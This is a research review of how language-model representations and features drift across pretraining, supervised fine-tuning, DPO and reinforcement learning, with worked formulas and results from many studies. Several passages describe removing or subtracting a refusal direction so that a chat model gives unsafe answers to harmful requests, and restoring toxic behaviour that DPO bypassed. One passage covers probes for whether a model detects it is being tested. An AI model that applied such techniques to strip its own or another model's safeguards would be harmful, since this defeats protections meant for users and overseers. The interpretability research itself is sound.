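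In Pythia-410M, some features responded to a single token, such as "century", and many of these existed before any training. This is possible because even a network with random weights receives the same list of numbers whenever the same token appears. Features for broader concepts took longer to form. One that eventually responded to "authentication", "getRole()" and other signs of user authentication would have started out as noise.

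To measure this growth, the team took the 25 inputs that most strongly activated feature $i$ at the end of training, and went back to see how alike their activations had been at each earlier step $t$:

$$M_i(t) = \overline{\text{sim}}(\text{top 25 inputs}) - \overline{\text{sim}}(\text{random inputs})$$

Here $\overline{\text{sim}}$ is the average cosine similarity over all pairs. $M_i$ was usually high from the start for single-token features, while for concept features it began low, rose gradually and levelled off. But choosing the inputs at the end of training leaves out any feature that formed partway through and later disappeared.

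Xu and colleagues report that a feature's direction also kept turning after its meaning had settled, and stabilised only late in training. Similarly, Wilam found that the most active neurons for a piece of Python grammar kept changing after the model had stopped getting better at predicting it. Some of the turning that Xu and colleagues saw could come from the SAEs, though, since each SAE gets some extra training that may move its directions even if the model hasn't changed. Running SAE-Track on many copies of one checkpoint would show how much the directions turn for this reason. Xu and colleagues did check that the overall convergence of the features was not an artefact of their procedure.

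### Harmfulness from random weights to a chat model

SAE-Track covers only pretraining, in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. In an exploratory analysis of Olmo 3 7B, researchers followed one concept, harmfulness, through 39 checkpoints from random weights to the finished chat model, Instruct. They collected about 1,000 requests for each of seven kinds of harm, including violence, financial crime and privacy violation. For each kind, they computed the difference between the model's mean activations at layer 15 on the harmful requests and on a set of harmless instructions.

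The alignment between each of the seven directions and the general harm direction was mostly set within the first few thousand of more than 900,000 training steps, and the angles between the seven changed little after about step 100,000. SFT later moved the privacy violation and hate speech directions somewhat closer to the general direction, but the seven never merged into one.

The directions themselves continued to turn, dividing training into three periods: early and middle pretraining, late pretraining up to the base model, and everything from SFT onwards. Directions were similar within each period but much less similar between periods. The largest single turn was between the base model and the SFT checkpoint.

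All seven directions turned at the same times, and the averages for harmful and harmless requests made their biggest jumps at the same checkpoints. This suggests that training was reorganising the whole activation space, not just how the model represents harmfulness. But some of the synchrony comes from the method, because all seven directions use the same harmless instructions. If the average for those instructions moves relative to the harmful requests, every direction turns.

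The directions also partly reflected wording. They separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of about 0.9 or more even in the network with random weights, which cannot have learned anything about harm. Rewording the test requests lowered the early scores for some kinds of harm to between 0.6 and 0.8. On another test set, where the harmless requests kept the structure of the harmful ones, the random network scored close to chance.

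The researchers then steered the Instruct model with directions from six checkpoints. Without steering, it refused about 31% of a mix of harmful and ordinary questions. Directions from the earliest checkpoints made its answers incoherent and didn't control refusal reliably, even after rescaling. Directions from step 100,000 onwards had modest, predictable effects. Directions from after SFT worked much better, and adding even a small amount of them sharply raised the refusal rate. Subtracting a direction lowered refusals only a little, so weakening the signal of harm was not enough to stop the model from refusing.

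The SFT and DPO checkpoints are closely related to the Instruct model, so their directions fit its activation space better than the base model's do. The comparison therefore doesn't show that base models represent harm poorly. A fairer one would steer each checkpoint with its own direction.

### The jump at SFT

The turn between Olmo 3's base model and its Instruct SFT checkpoint may be the result of two rounds of SFT. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the Instruct version is trained first on about 2.3 million reasoning examples and then on about 2.2 million examples without the reasoning.

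The jump also appears in Olmo's Think reasoning models, which have only the first of these rounds. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares probe directions for whether a prompt is a test of the model. The cosine between the base model's direction and those of later checkpoints was 0.72 in the 7B model (about 44 degrees) and 0.83 in the 32B model (about 34 degrees). Among the SFT, DPO and final checkpoints, it was at least 0.998 (less than 4 degrees).

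*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) found a similar pattern for a third concept in an older model, OLMo-2 7B, by testing how well the model recalls information from its prompt. The model failed 194 times out of 400 as a base model, 58 times after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 after RLVR. A probe's accuracy at decoding the same information rose from 79% to 95% at SFT and then levelled off. SFT may have made existing information easier for the probe to read, so the jump doesn't prove that the representation first formed at that stage.

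Reinforcement learning came last in that model, when there was little left to gain. AI2 has also trained versions of Olmo 3 with reinforcement learning directly after pretraining. In one of them, trained on code with GRPO, recall fell from 59% to 51% over 2,400 steps, but the accuracy of refitted probes showed no trend. The probes could apparently still read the information, though their results can't rule out a small loss.

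### Fitting a capsule to a concept

*Capsule Lens* applies the same measure to three kinds of training. It fits a simple shape, a capsule, to the region that a concept's examples occupy.

The first step is to find the axis. Each of the $m$ activations $x_i$ is scaled to length 1, and their average, also scaled to length 1, is the axis $a$:

$$a = \frac{\bar r}{\lVert \bar r\rVert}, \qquad \bar r = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{x_i}{\lVert x_i\rVert}$$

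Next comes the span, the cosine distance from the axis to the example furthest from it in angle:

$$s = \max_i\,\big(1-\cos(x_i,a)\big)$$

Finally, the norm band runs from the length of the shortest activation to the length of the longest.

Suppose a concept has three examples, with activations (4, 3), (8, −6) and (7, 0). Scaled to length 1, they become (0.8, 0.6), (0.8, −0.6) and (1, 0). Their average points along the first coordinate, so the axis is (1, 0). The first two examples each have a cosine of 0.8 with the axis, so the span is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The original lengths are 5, 10 and 7, so the norm band runs from 5 to 10.

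The team normally fitted each capsule to 50 examples and tested it on 50 others, about 94% of which fell inside. To measure drift, they fitted a new capsule at every checkpoint and compared its axis, span and norm band with those at the start.

### Three training runs

The first run pretrained a CLIP model on public image collections. The team measured change from epoch 10, because a network with random weights has no meaningful concept axes. After that point, the axes still turned at every depth the team checked. In the last block of layers, they turned by about 70 to 83 degrees and the average span shrank from 0.61 to 0.28, but in blocks 2 to 8 the spans widened.

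In the second run, the team used PPO and LoRA to train Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures. Almost all the movement of the axes was in the last layer, where they turned by an average cosine distance of about 0.026, or 13 degrees, in 200 steps. The last layer's norm band narrowed within 50 steps and then stayed the same while the axes kept turning.

The third run trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 500 school mathematics problems for 750 steps of GRPO. Accuracy on new problems rose from 51.2% to 53.6%. Most of the 18 concepts, which included addition, dollars and hours, barely changed. The average axis drift was below 0.000007 (about 0.2 degrees) at every layer. But in the last layer, seven of the spans changed by more than 0.005. The span for "minute" shrank from 0.711 to 0.594, which means its most distant example went from 73 to 66 degrees off the axis.

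### How far to trust the capsules

The visual capsules hardly distinguish one concept from another. The team tested them on equal numbers of examples with and without the concept, and measured what share of the examples inside each capsule had the concept. Chance would give 50%. In the language part of Qwen2-VL the share was 50.7%, so a typical capsule for "dog" would also contain roughly 92% of pictures without a dog. The drift under PPO is therefore mostly a change in how the model represents pictures in general. The capsules for mathematical concepts did somewhat better, at 60.7%.

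The spans depend on very few examples. When the team ignored the most extreme 5% of points, the average span fell by 17 to 29%, depending on the type of concept. GRPO narrowed the span for "minute" by 16%. With 50 examples per capsule, two or three of them moving inwards could explain the whole change, and the axis barely moved, which is consistent with this. The gain in accuracy was also small, at 2.4 points. On a test of 500 problems, for example, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points.

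Axes are more stable than spans, but they also have sampling error. Two axes fitted to separate sets of 50 pictures of the same concept differed by an average cosine distance of 0.014, more than half of the drift under PPO. Using the same pictures at every checkpoint removes much of this error, so 0.014 is a strict standard. The GRPO drifts are about 2,000 times smaller, so the team almost certainly reused its examples there.

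Converting the results for concept directions and axes to angles shows how widely they vary:

| Training | Model | What turned | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, after epoch 10 | CLIP | Concept axes, last block | 70–83° |
| Base model to later stages | Olmo 7B and 32B | Direction for "this is a test" | 44° and 34° |
| Between SFT, DPO and final model | Olmo 7B and 32B | Direction for "this is a test" | under 4° |
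| PPO with LoRA, 200 steps | Qwen2-VL | Concept axes, last layer | about 13° |
| GRPO, 750 steps | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Concept axes | about 0.2° or less |
| GRPO, public checkpoint (Nabi) | Qwen3-0.6B | Mathematics versus trivia | about 63° |

The last two rows are both for GRPO, but their angles differ by a factor of about 300. One reason is that an axis, unlike a concept direction, averages only the examples that have the concept, with nothing subtracted, so it includes whatever all activations share. Suppose cat is at (100, 1) and dog is at (100, −1). If training swapped them, the direction from cat to dog would turn by 180 degrees, but each axis would turn by only about 1 degree. An axis can therefore drift by only 0.2 degrees even when the relations between concepts change a lot.

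The runs also differ in almost everything else. The CLIP model started from random weights and trained for many epochs, while Qwen2-VL trained for 200 steps with LoRA. Two runs tracked visual concepts and the other tracked mathematical ones. Each run was done only once. *Capsule Lens* therefore treats its results as hypotheses. To isolate the effect of a stage, researchers would have to train separate copies of one checkpoint with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on the same prompts, repeat each run with several seeds, and track the same concepts in all of them.

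## Why does fine-tuning on one task move other concepts?

A model uses the same weights for every input, so a training step on one example also changes the activations for others. How much another input's activations change depends on how closely they already resemble those of the training example. For one step in one linear layer, we can calculate this change exactly.

### One step in one layer

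A linear layer multiplies an activation $x$ by a weight matrix $W$ to produce $h = Wx$. Training computes the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to $h$, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each entry of $h$ rises. Because $h = Wx$, the gradient with respect to the weights is $gx^{\mathsf T}$, and a step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by

$$\Delta W = -\eta\, g x^{\mathsf T}$$

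A different input $x'$ passes through the same changed weights, so its output moves by

$$\Delta h' = \Delta W\,x' = -\eta\, g\,(x\cdot x')$$

The dot product $x\cdot x'$ is a single number, so $x'$ can only move along the line that $g$ defines, and $g$ comes entirely from the training example. If both inputs have length 1, the dot product is their cosine similarity, and the training example moves by $-\eta g$. An input with a similarity of 0.8 to it moves 0.8 times as far in the same direction, one with a similarity of −0.5 moves half as far in the opposite direction, and an orthogonal input doesn't move.

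Suppose the training example is about cats, and "dog" has a similarity of 0.8 to it and "lorry" 0.1. A step that moves "cat" by 1 unit then moves "dog" by 0.8 and "lorry" by 0.1. "Dog" and "lorry" have moved 0.7 units relative to each other, although neither appeared in training. If they had been equally similar to the example, the distance between them would not have changed.

The formula also applies to a concept direction. If $d$ is the difference of means at the layer's input, the difference at its output is $Wd$, and the step changes that by $-\eta g\,(x\cdot d)$. The score $x\cdot d$ measures how much of the concept $x$ contains. A mathematics problem that scores zero for harm therefore does not change the harm direction, but one with a large positive or negative score rotates or rescales it. A dataset can therefore change a concept it never mentions, such as harm, if every request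 in it is clearly harmless.

Real training adds up many such steps. Their effects accumulate where the gradients agree and cancel where they point in opposite directions.

### From one layer to a deep network

In a deep network, a step changes every layer at once. A similar formula still holds, but a more complicated measure of similarity replaces the dot product. Ren and Sutherland derived a version for predictions in 2024, in "Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning". *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses it to describe how training on the pair $(x, y)$ changes the model's log-probabilities for another prompt $x'$:

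$$\Delta \log \pi(y\mid x') \approx -\eta\;\mathcal{A}(x')\;\mathcal{K}(x',x)\;\mathcal{G}(x,y)$$

$\mathcal{G}$ is the gradient on the training example and corresponds to $g$. The kernel $\mathcal{K}$ replaces the dot product. It compares how the outputs for $x$ and $x'$ respond to a small change in each weight, so it is large when both outputs depend on the same weights in the same way. $\mathcal{A}$ converts a change in the model's raw scores into a change in log-probabilities. The formula omits terms that become negligible as the learning rate shrinks.

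Long answers complicate this, because the input for each token includes all the answer tokens before it. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* therefore applies the formula only to an answer's first token. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the same kind of decomposition to SFT and DPO. GRPO is harder to analyse, partly because the answers it trains on change at every iteration.

The kernel may also change during training. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) tested 14 language tasks and found that a fixed kernel doesn't always describe fine-tuning well. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) added a penalty on the squared distance between the weights and their starting values, and proved an upper limit on how far a model trained this way can stray from its linear approximation. However,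 the limit grows with training time, and the proof assumes a squared-error loss, which is not the usual loss for language models. A strong penalty can also keep the model from learning the task.

The one-step formula therefore predicts which inputs an update will disturb better than it predicts where they will end up after thousands of steps.

### Bergadena and Milan

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* tests whether similarity predicts the damage. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 questions it could already answer and 8,000 it could not. Within one or two passes through the data, the model learned the question format and answered 93% of a separate set of familiar questions correctly. As it then learned the new facts, its accuracy on that set fell by about 15 points. When the team trained only on familiar questions, accuracy stayed level.

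The model might have picked up a habit of guessing or run out of room for facts, or the new facts might have interfered with similar old ones. The team invented places and assigned them to countries. Some names recombined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others were random identifiers. The model learned all the facts in both cases. With a million new facts, its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the names were realistic, but by at most 4 when they were identifiers. A guessing habit or a shortage of room should have done similar damage in both cases, so interference is the more likely explanation.

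The team also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of each realistic name with random ones. For each kind, they measured the similarity to real cities before any fine-tuning, then trained the model on 10,000 facts:

| Invented names | Average cosine with real cities | Accuracy lost on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
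| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The type of answer made little difference. With a million facts, realistic names lowered the score by 38 to 41 points whether the answers were real countries, invented countries or identifiers.

The team explains these results with a formula similar to the one for a single layer. It treats the model's stored facts as one matrix, in which the activation for a place acts as a key to its country. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece shifts its answer for Milan towards Greece, in proportion to the overlap between the two keys. The model forgets that Milan is in Italy only when the total shift exceeds the margin by which Italy outscored the other countries. This may be why the identifiers did only a fifth as much damage as the realistic names, even though their cosine with real cities was nearly two-thirds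 that of the realistic names. The derivation relies on simplifying assumptions that don't hold in the experiments, such as a different answer for every new fact, so the team uses it to predict only the order of the damage, not its size.

The one-step formula also treats the keys as fixed, but they moved. In the run with 10,000 realistic names, the cosine between pairs of real places changed by about 0.07 on average. The real places also moved away from the invented ones, and the average cosine between the two groups fell by about 0.09. Under the formula, similar inputs move in the same direction, so we wouldn't expect this separation. The team suggests that the model gathers the new places into their own clusters and pushes their neighbours aside.

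### Why self-distillation helps

Self-distillation reduced both the forgetting and the rearrangement. The team first taught the model the format by training it on familiar questions for one pass, and saved a copy. They then trained it on the full mixture, with a penalty for differences between its output probabilities and the copy's. Accuracy on familiar facts outside the training data fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model learned nearly as many new facts. With the invented names, the average change in cosine similarity between real places was about 0.02 instead of 0.07.

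The penalty applies only to the training questions, but it can still protect other facts because they share activation patterns with those questions. Without the penalty, training would damage the facts through this same overlap. Only the most probable tokens matter. Applying the penalty to the copy's 76 most probable tokens kept the loss to about 3 points, but with 76 random tokens the loss was about 10 points, the same as with ordinary SFT.

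A penalty on how far the weights moved from a saved copy, similar to the one in Rahimi Afzal and colleagues' proof, also left the loss near 10 points. A stronger penalty reduced forgetting, but the model then learned fewer new facts. Such a penalty limits the size of the update regardless of which inputs it affects. It can make the linear approximation more accurate, but that approximation already includes interference between similar inputs.

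Another approach is to train only some of the weights. When the team trained only the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, the model kept 93% accuracy on familiar facts but learned just 1% of the new ones. Training only these layers is useful if a developer wants to teach a format and no new facts. Training only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, gave almost the same results as training all the weights.

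Self-distillation also helped on Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset, but the evidence is weaker. Accuracy on known facts was 79.5% after SFT and 85.2% after self-distillation, a difference of 13 questions out of 229.

### Stable activations, unstable features

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) trained four copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small model already tuned to follow instructions, on one task each. The tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another, doing school mathematics, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. Chopra then compared each copy with the original on test examples from its own task.

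The cosine between old and new activations never fell below 0.96. But when Chopra ran both sets of activations through a frozen SAE trained on the original model, the features matched much less closely. For the sentence task at layer 22, the cosine between the two lists of features was 0.557 (0.509 according to the paper's introduction). It was about 0.71 for mathematics and refusals, and 0.873 for the tool-calling copy, which was trained on only 50 examples.

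Part of this gap is real, because activations can change substantially while their raw cosine stays at 0.96. That cosine corresponds to an angle of 16 degrees, and a vector that turns that far without changing length moves by 28% of its length. Activations also tend to share a large common component, which keeps their cosines high. Suppose each activation is the sum of a shared part of length 3 and, at right angles to it, an input-dependent part of length 1. If training turns the input-dependent part by 50 degrees, the raw cosine is still 0.964, but the cosine for the input-dependent part alone is only 0.64. Chopra's SAEs subtract a fixed vector before extracting features. If that vector captures most of the shared part, the SAE cosine will be much lower than the raw one even if the SAE adds no error of its own.

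The SAE probably adds some of the measured change, because its cut-off can exaggerate small movements. A dictionary with many similar features can also swap one for a near-duplicate, and the cosine then treats the two as unrelated. Chopra argues that any change in the features must reflect a genuine shift, since the SAE's weights are frozen. Frozen weights do guarantee that the activations changed, but the concepts may have changed less than the features did. One could test this by adding random vectors of the same size as the real movement to the original activations and measuring how far the SAE cosine falls. Without that test, the safest reading is that the raw cosine understates the change and the SAE cosine overstates it.

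Chopra also found that a single direction in layer 7 accounted for 68% to 89% of the variance in how the activations moved, depending on the task. The one-step formula predicts roughly this if most of the gradients point in similar directions, though a few tokens with very large activations could produce the same pattern. When Chopra nudged the original activations along the main directions, some of the features that switched on or off had no apparent connection to the task. However, an AI model sorted the features by their published descriptions, so a poorly described feature could look unrelated when it wasn't.

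### A hundred features

Fine-tuning changes many features, but some more than others. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 817 mathematics problems and examined layer 25. The 100 features that changed most accounted for 25% of the total change, and the other features accounted for the rest. The entries of the raw activations changed more evenly.

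Setting the most-changed features to zero quickly lowered the model's accuracy in mathematics, while setting random features to zero did little. This comparison is weaker than it sounds because most of an SAE's features are inactive on any given input, so setting random ones to zero usually changes nothing. A fairer comparison would use features that are just as active on mathematics problems but changed less.

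Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict the changes before training. They put worked solutions in the prompt, which alters the activations without changing the weights, and recorded which features changed most. Of the top 100, 57 were also among the 100 that changed most in fine-tuning. They then measured how strongly questions from other subjects activated the predicted features. Performance tended to change more after fine-tuning in subjects that activated these features more strongly, with correlations above 0.7 in three models. The test, MMLU-Pro, has 14 subjects, so each correlation rests on at most 14 points. As in the experiment on place names, overlap measured before training helped predict where the side effects would appear.

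### Old features or new ones?

Researchers disagree about whether fine-tuning mainly reuses a model's existing features or creates new ones. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues argue for reuse in *Feature Drift* (2026). They trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and applied them to the chat versions. Unexplained variance rose by about 5% when they switched from web text to chat conversations, and by only another 2% to 3% when they moved from the base model to the chat model. SAEs trained on the chat models did better, despite having a quarter as much training data. But those SAEs had also trained on conversations, so their advantage doesn't prove that the chat models had new features.

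The team then looked at tokens whose activations differed clearly between the two models, with a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. Of the features active in either model on such a token, only 10% to 50% were active in both. The old dictionary still described the chat activations fairly well, so the team concluded that the chat model was using old features in new places. But the SAE's squared error was 30% to 70% of the squared distance between the two models' activations, so the part it missed could contain something new. Thresholds can also lower the overlap, as they can in Chopra's data.

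Galichin and colleagues' most direct evidence comes from refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They computed the difference between the chat model's mean activations for harmful and harmless requests, a direction known to control refusal. Then they tried to rebuild it from the 64 base-model features that best distinguished the two kinds of request in the chat model. Removing the rebuilt direction from the chat model's activations cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from about 100% to about 10%, as removing the original direction did. Adding the rebuilt direction made the model refuse about half of a set of harmless requests. For comparison, they built another direction from the 64 features that best distinguished the requests in the base model, only five of which were in the first set. This direction worked much less well, and removing it left about 70% of responses safe.

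So features that already existed in the base model can largely control refusal. But the first rebuilt direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the original, so it captured about 26% of the original's squared length. The rest could come from other old features or from new ones. The second direction had a cosine similarity of 0.34, so it may have worked less well partly because it was further from the original, regardless of which features it was built from.

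Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, used crosscoders to compare the same base and chat models. Earlier work had found many features with no direction in the base model, which looked like concepts that chat training had created. Minder and colleagues showed that most such features in their own standard crosscoder were artefacts of its training loss, which penalises the length of every decoder vector. If a feature is weak in the base model, the crosscoder can lower the penalty by shrinking the feature's base vector to zero and accepting a small reconstruction error. It can also rebuild the concept in the base model from other features, which makes the original feature look specific to the chat model.

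To detect both problems, the team measured how much of each supposedly new feature was present in the base model's activations. They scaled the feature's chat direction to fit each model's activations as well as possible, and compared the two scaling factors:

$$\nu = \frac{\beta_{\text{base}}}{\beta_{\text{chat}}}$$

A value near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a value near 1 means it is equally present in both models. The team ran the same test separately on the part of the activations that the crosscoder rebuilt and the part it missed. Most of the 3,176 "chat-only" features in the standard crosscoder failed the test.

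The team then trained a crosscoder that limits the number of active features instead of penalising the length of their vectors. It produced fewer chat-only features, but most of them passed. They included features for false claims by the user, questions about the model's own experiences and several kinds of request the model refuses.

These features also affected the model's behaviour. The team took the 3,176 features most specific to the chat model, added half of them at a time to the base model's activations, and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. At the start of a response, the more chat-specific half closed 50% of the gap between the base and chat models' predictions, while the other half closed only 6%. Over whole responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoder did not reconstruct mattered at least as much as the part it did.

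The two studies' findings conflict less than they seem to, because their methods define a new feature differently. Suppose the base model has a direction for danger, which it uses when reading crime reports. After chat training, the same direction appears at the marker that opens the model's turn whenever the user's request is harmful. A frozen SAE would show an old feature firing in a new place. A crosscoder compares the two models on the same token, where only the chat model has the direction, so it could report a chat-only feature. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish this case from a new concept. The case may be common, because 40% of their chat-only features fired mainly on the markers that structure a conversation.

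There is strong evidence that fine-tuning reuses old features, but much weaker evidence that it creates new directions. To show that a direction is new, researchers would have to search for it in the base model across many kinds of text, not only on the tokens where the chat model uses it. Chat training combines SFT with preference training, so neither study isolates the effect of SFT.

### Why later layers change more

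Chopra found the largest changes in the deepest layer tested, as many fine-tuning studies do. Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, tested how general this pattern is with 240 training runs on 15 models, from 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Billa used Procrustes distance to compare activations before and after training at seven depths, then fitted a line to the amount of change by depth. Under ordinary training, change increased towards the output in 189 of 190 runs. The slope tended to be steeper when the new objective's gradients differed more from those of pretraining.

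One possible reason is that later layers receive larger gradients because they are closer to the loss. To test this, Billa rescaled every layer's update after each step to 0.1% of the size of that layer's weights, keeping its direction, so every layer moved by the same relative amount. The slopes below are for next-token prediction, the loss that SFT also uses. For the two larger models, the middle column gives the range across all tested models in the same family, including the small ones.

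| Model | Slope, ordinary training | Slope, equal updates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| OPT-125m | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| CodeGen-350M | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.18 to 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.13 to 0.17 | 0.27 |

Among the small models, the slope remained in GPT-2 and OPT, where the feed-forward part of a layer takes the output of the attention part as input. It shrank or disappeared in CodeGen and Pythia, where both parts take the same input. This link between layer design and slope did not hold in the larger models, since the larger Pythia model had a clear slope and the larger OPT model a weaker one. Gradient size therefore explains all of the pattern in some models and little of it in others, and Billa's data don't provide a simple rule for which.

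The slope often became negative under equal updates when the objective pulled matching texts together and pushed others apart. Such objectives give the early layers of text-generating models almost no gradient, so enlarging the updates there mostly amplifies noise. A negative slope here is therefore weak evidence of how the model would otherwise have changed.

A positive slope under equal updates is also ambiguous. Billa takes it as a sign of structure in the model, such as later layers being more specialised. But each layer's activations also carry the changes from all earlier layers, so change can build up with depth even if every layer is equally specialised. All the runs used Wikipedia text, and none used instruction data or RLHF, so the results may not apply to the training of chat models.

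The models also differed in how much of the change was in the last layer. By a measure based on CKA, the last layer accounted for 98% of the change across the seven depths in GPT-2 and nearly all of it in OPT, but only 47% in Pythia. A study of only a middle layer could therefore find almost no drift in one model and a good deal in another, even after the same fine-tuning.

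## What do preference training and reinforcement learning change inside a model?

Preference training and reinforcement learning set targets for a model's answers but leave its activations free to change. In most experiments so far, they have changed the representations of concepts less than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has, though there are large exceptions. The changes are often in when existing features activate. Neither the choice of method nor a penalty on changed answers reliably predicts how the model's representations will change.

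### What the objectives hold in place

RLHF usually maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot|x)\big)\big]$$

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, and π and π₀ are the model in training and its frozen starting copy, as before. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart their answer probabilities are:

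$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}$$

It is 0 when both models give every answer the same probability, and large when the trained model favours answers that the copy would rarely give. If the model could represent any distribution, the best one would be

$$\pi^*(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y|x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20% of the time, and the reward is 0 for A and 1 for B. With β = 1, the best policy gives B about 40% of the time. With β = 0.1, it gives B more than 99.9% of the time.

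DPO comes from the same objective. Solving the last formula for the reward gives β log(π*/π₀) plus a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt. That term cancels when we compare two answers, so we can replace the reward model with β log(π/π₀). This gives the DPO loss shown earlier.

That loss constrains the model less than the KL penalty does, because it depends only on the gap in this quantity between the two answers. Suppose both answers start at a probability of 1%, and training lowers the preferred one to 0.5% and the rejected one to 0.1%. The loss falls because the gap has grown by β log 5, even though the preferred answer has become less likely. The 1.4% of probability that the two answers lost has gone to other answers.

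Neither objective includes a term for activations. The last step of a language model multiplies an activation h by a matrix U to get a score for each token. If training rotated h and applied the matching rotation to U, the scores would stay the same, so the KL divergence would be zero even though the cosine distance between old and new activations could take any value. Nothing pushes training towards such a rotation, but the objective doesn't prevent it. In practice, a penalty on outputs can still limit changes inside the model, as self-distillation did in the experiment with invented place names.

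### How DPO made GPT-2 less toxic

An early experiment showed that DPO can change a model's behaviour considerably while barely changing its weights. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied toxic language in GPT-2 medium, a small model with 24 layers. Each neuron i in a feed-forward layer has a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ, and the layer adds

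$$\sum_i m_i v_i,\qquad m_i=\mathrm{GELU}(x\cdot k_i)$$

to the activation. The key determines how strongly the neuron fires on activation x, and the value is what the neuron then adds. The function GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into small negative numbers or almost zero.

The team trained a probe to recognise toxic comments and looked for value vectors pointing in a similar direction to the probe. Several of these vectors made swear words or insults more likely. Subtracting one of them from the last layer's activations lowered the toxicity score from 0.45 to 0.31 on prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. DPO on about 6,000 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations lowered it to 0.21.

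After DPO, every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, and the toxic value vectors were practically unchanged. But the neurons that write those vectors fired less, because their inputs had shifted out of the region that activates them. Tiny changes to many neurons in earlier layers caused this shift. Most of those neurons were inactive on these prompts, but an inactive neuron still adds a small negative multiple of its value vector, and together these contributions were enough to move the inputs. The toxic behaviour could also be restored without retraining the model. DPO had therefore bypassed the toxic neurons without removing them.

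The drop in firing is better evidence for this than the unchanged weights, since a short round of training usually leaves weights close to where they started. The team generated the toxic continuations for the training data by steering GPT-2 with the same probe it used to find the toxic vectors, so DPO trained the model against the direction under study. Kinds of toxicity that the probe misses might respond differently.

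Lee and colleagues suggest that the KL term in preference training keeps the changes small and spread across layers. They didn't test this, and the term penalises changes in the answers rather than in the weights. The short training run might explain the small changes equally well.

Later evidence about refusal is consistent with the bypass. Galichin and colleagues could largely control a chat model's refusals with features from its base model, but the chat model had also had SFT, so the result doesn't show what DPO does on its own. Sinha and colleagues cite the GPT-2 experiment as showing that DPO moves toxic features from early layers to later ones, but the experiment's main finding was that the toxic vectors stayed where they were and fired less.

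### Why a model's own answers move it less

In SFT, the model learns from answers that someone else wrote. In PPO and GRPO, it learns from its own. This matters because, for any model, the average gradient over its own answers is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y|x)\big]=0$$

A model that trained on all its own answers with equal weight would therefore not change, on average, because training changes it only when the reward favours some answers over others. A model that trains on another writer's answers also has to learn that writer's vocabulary, length and layout, even if its own answers were already correct. In the earlier one-step formula, this extra learning makes the gradient g larger, so the representations of inputs that resemble the training examples also move further.

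In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with SFT or GRPO on mathematics, science questions or software tool use. GRPO improved the new skill while scores on six unrelated benchmarks barely changed. SFT reached similar skill only with large losses on those benchmarks, and the 7B and 14B versions did no better in a test on science questions.

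The team also compared activations on random Wikipedia paragraphs, using models that had reached similar accuracy on the new task. Similarity to the starting model was 0.94 after GRPO and 0.56 after SFT. The measure is a version of CKA that counts only pairs of paragraphs close to each other in both models, so these scores aren't comparable with ordinary CKA scores. GRPO ran without a KL penalty, so its higher score can't be due to one.

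Unlike SFT, GRPO trains on the model's own answers and uses wrong answers as well as right ones. To separate the effects of these two differences, Shenfeld and colleagues tried a simpler method that trains only on the model's own correct answers. Models trained this way forgot roughly as little as those trained with GRPO. Models trained with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no frozen copy, used both right and wrong answers written by other models and forgot roughly as much as those trained with SFT. The source of the answers therefore mattered more than the use of wrong ones. Lai and colleagues also found in 2025 that RL causes less forgetting, but they attribute this to the use of wrong answers.

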